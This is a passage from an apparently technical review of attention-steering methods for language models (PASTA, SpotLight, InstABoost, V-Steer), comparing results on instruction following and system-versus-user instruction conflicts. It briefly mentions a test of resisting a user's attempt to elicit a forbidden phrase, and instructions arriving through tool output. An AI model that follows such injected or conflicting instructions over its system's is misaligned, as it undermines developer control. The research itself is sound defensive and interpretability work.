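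They also built 300 conversations of five turns, each turn with its own query. Accuracy fell over the conversation by an average of 18.2 per cent without steering and 9.3 per cent with SpotLight. Extra attention to the instructions can therefore reduce the decline, as it did with split-softmax. But SpotLight also improved accuracy at every turn, including the first, so it did more than reverse a loss of attention that had built up over earlier turns.

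Guardieiro and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found a different ranking. The table gives the percentage of successful replies for four groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persona | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Emotion | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Question answering | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
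| Toxicity | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

Steering helped most when the instruction set a character or a mood, and none of the methods improved question answering. Guardieiro and colleagues write that InstABoost never did worse than the instruction alone, but its toxicity score was two points lower, with a margin of error of about nine points. The comparison also depends on tuning, because they could choose InstABoost's multiplier, eᴮ, from a range of 1 to 20 and SpotLight's target from five values, but kept PASTA's settings fixed. Each of the two papers found its own method best overall.

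Strong steering can make replies worse. In one example from Guardieiro and colleagues, the model had to sound sad while answering "How do you define art?" With a SpotLight target of 0.2, it still answered the question. With a target of 0.4, it talked only about its sadness, and the relevance score given by a language model judge fell from 2 to 0. With InstABoost, the reply stayed relevant at a multiplier of 19, but the fluency score was 1, compared with 2 at a multiplier of 3. Venkateswaran and Contractor got incoherent text when they set SpotLight's target very high.

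SpotLight might lose relevance because its rule disturbs heads that had little to do with the instruction. If a head gives the instruction an attention mass of only 0.001 because it mainly processes the user's question, SpotLight with a target of 0.4 raises that mass to 0.29. InstABoost, which applies a constant boost, raises it to only 0.02 with a multiplier of 19, so it mostly leaves such heads alone.

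### Why weights give only partial control

Steering by weights has a more basic limit, because a position's contribution also depends on its value vector, as the two-turn example at the start of this report illustrated. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, write the contribution of position t, through one head, to the score of a possible next word as

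cₜ = αₜ × (vₜ · r)

where r is the direction in the head's output that directly raises that word's score. If vₜ · r is close to zero, extra attention does almost nothing. If it is negative, extra attention is counterproductive. With a value of −0.2, raising the weight from 0.10 to 0.45 changes the contribution from −0.02 to −0.09.

They studied conflicts between a system message and a user's message, such as when the system message asks for at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. Developers want the system message to take priority, but Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B followed it in 4 to 18 per cent of such cases.

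Their method, V-Steer, edits the value vectors:

1. It runs the model once on the prompt and takes the most likely first word of the reply.
2. In every head, it calculates how much each of the two conflicting instructions contributes to that word's score.
3. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more, it multiplies the value vectors of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25.
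4. The model then writes its reply with the edited vectors.

With V-Steer, the models followed the system message in 70 to 92 per cent of cases. Steering by attention weights alone reached 58 to 79 per cent and scored below V-Steer in every setting. It also took 2.4 times as long per token, because fast implementations of attention never store the full set of weights that steering has to change. Zeng and colleagues based the weight-only method on PASTA but applied it either to the heads V-Steer had chosen or to all heads, so the result doesn't show how well PASTA would have worked on heads selected by its own procedure.

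Changing the weights alone still gave far more control than no steering. One possible reason for the remaining gap is that an attention weight can't exceed 1. Suppose a system instruction's value would add 0.5 to a score at a weight of 1, but its weight is 0.6, so it contributes 0.30. Raising the weight to 1 would increase the contribution only to 0.50, while multiplying the value vector by 3.5 would increase it to 1.05. Editing a value vector also leaves the other positions' contributions in that head unchanged, whereas raising one weight lowers the others.

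The choice of heads also mattered. When Zeng and colleagues edited only the heads that V-Steer had not selected in Llama-3.1-8B, the model followed the system message in 5 to 16 per cent of cases, about as rarely as without steering. Editing a random half of the heads raised this to 59 to 69 per cent. Editing every head worked slightly better than editing V-Steer's selection but produced 14 times as many repetitive, broken replies, though these made up only 0.29 per cent of replies. Contributions calculated from both weights and values therefore identified heads that affect which instruction the model follows.

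V-Steer also has drawbacks. A simpler version, which edits whole messages instead of the conflicting instructions, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy from 66.1 to 57.6 per cent. Weaker suppression of the user's message reduced the loss to 1.9 points, but the model then followed the system message in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent at full strength. V-Steer barely helped when the conflicting instruction came from the output of a tool such as a search engine.

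Zeng and colleagues warn that high scores can be misleading when steering is very strong. In one test, the model had to resist a user's attempt to make it output a forbidden phrase. Extreme steering raised the score partly because the model's text became too garbled to contain the phrase.

### More attention without better performance

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, boosted attention to function words and saw no overall benefit. They had found that in small language models, averaged over all heads, the attention weight on a token 80 positions back was 82 to 92 per cent lower than the weight on a token five positions back. They wondered whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry information across this distance.

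To test the idea, they added up to 2.0 to the scores of all such tokens in every head and layer. At the highest setting, attention to them rose by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B and 24 per cent in LLaMA-1B. The effects on prediction were small or harmful:

| Model | Effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-1B | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | Average gain of 1.6 points at 10 to 30 tokens and average loss of 0.3 points at 40 to 90, about zero overall |
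| LLaMA-3B | Loss of up to 5 points |

The points measure "degradation", but the paper doesn't define it for the experiment. The two LLaMA models had only two runs each, so the finding of harm to LLaMA-3B is tentative. All the models were small, and none were trained as assistants. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, so the boost may not have raised attention at the longer distances where they expected it to matter.

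They conclude that function words help through the information in their vectors, not through the attention they receive. Their evidence is that inserting commas between neighbouring content words, roughly at clause boundaries, harmed predictions less than inserting random words. But they also inserted the random words at random positions, which may explain part of the difference.

Dangal and Shakya also argue that a steep fall in attention doesn't predict poor recall, but one of their main comparisons is evidence against this. Attention fell more steeply in LLaMA-1B than in OPT-1.3B, and LLaMA-1B was also worse at recalling a name from 80 tokens back. It ranked the right name above three others in 58.5 per cent of trials, compared with 84.0 per cent for OPT-1.3B. The results within each model support their argument better, since recall improved with distance even though attention fell. But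 the experiment changed the spacing between the facts along with the distance, which could also have affected recall.

### When steering works

These results are compatible because the interventions increase attention to different parts of the text. An instruction is a short span whose value vectors contain information relevant to the reply. If the model is underusing that information, more attention to the span can change the reply. Function words are scattered throughout the text, and most have no special connection to the word the model is predicting.

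The size of the change also differs. Adding 2 to the scores of an instruction with an attention mass of 0.10 makes that mass 4.5 times as large. If function words already hold half of a head's attention, adding 2 to all their scores raises their combined mass from 0.50 to only 0.88, because they share the gain. The measured rises of 16 and 24 per cent were even smaller. The function-word experiment shows that moving some attention needn't improve predictions, but it is not a strong test of whether large, targeted changes can control a model.

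Steering can put too much attention on even a well-chosen span. It improved performance on the persona and emotion tasks because success there depended mostly on the instruction. Answering a question also requires the text that loses attention, which may be why steering did not help with question answering.

### Why control is not explanation

Suppose a system prompt has an instruction to use French, but the conversation is in English. In a simplified model with one head, the prompt has a weight of 0.10 and its value adds 2.0 to the score for French. The conversation has a weight of 0.90 and its value adds 1.0 to the score for English. English scores higher, 0.90 to 0.20. Adding 2 to the prompt's attention scores changes the weights to 0.45 and 0.55, so French scores higher, 0.90 to 0.55.

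Changing the attention weights fixes the reply, but this doesn't show that the model used English because it gave the prompt too little attention. Two other changes also make French win. One is making the prompt's value vector five times as long with the original weights, which gives French 1.00 to English's 0.90. The other is cutting the conversation's value for English from 1.0 to 0.2.

Steering can also make a model favour either of two conflicting instructions. In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues put two such instructions in the user's message, attributing one to a chief executive and the other to an intern. Boosting the intern's instruction and suppressing the executive's reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B followed the executive from 42 to 15 per cent in the simpler prompts. Being able to steer a model towards an instruction therefore doesn't show that the instruction explained the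 original reply, because the same reasoning could apply to two instructions that contradict each other.

The steered model also performs a different computation from the original. A change in one layer alters the weights in later layers, and InstABoost and SpotLight intervene in every layer. Their effect therefore combines thousands of direct and indirect changes, which a heat map of the unmodified weights does not show.

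None of this makes steering less useful, since developers can judge it by whether the replies improve, but it does matter for claims that combine control with interpretability, such as the suggestion that DialoGraph's strategy graph would help developers control its bargaining. Even if editing the graph's weights changed the model's next offer, the original weights might incorrectly explain its previous one.

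Steering experiments could help show whether attention weights explain a model's behavior if researchers first made predictions from the original weights. Zeng and colleagues show one failed reply in which attention was concentrated on the user's instruction instead of the system's. A proper test would use the unmodified weights to predict, over many prompts, which instruction the model will follow and how much the reply will change when the weight on each instruction is slightly reduced. Comparing these predictions with ones made from both the weights and the value vectors would show how much predictive information is missing from the weights alone.
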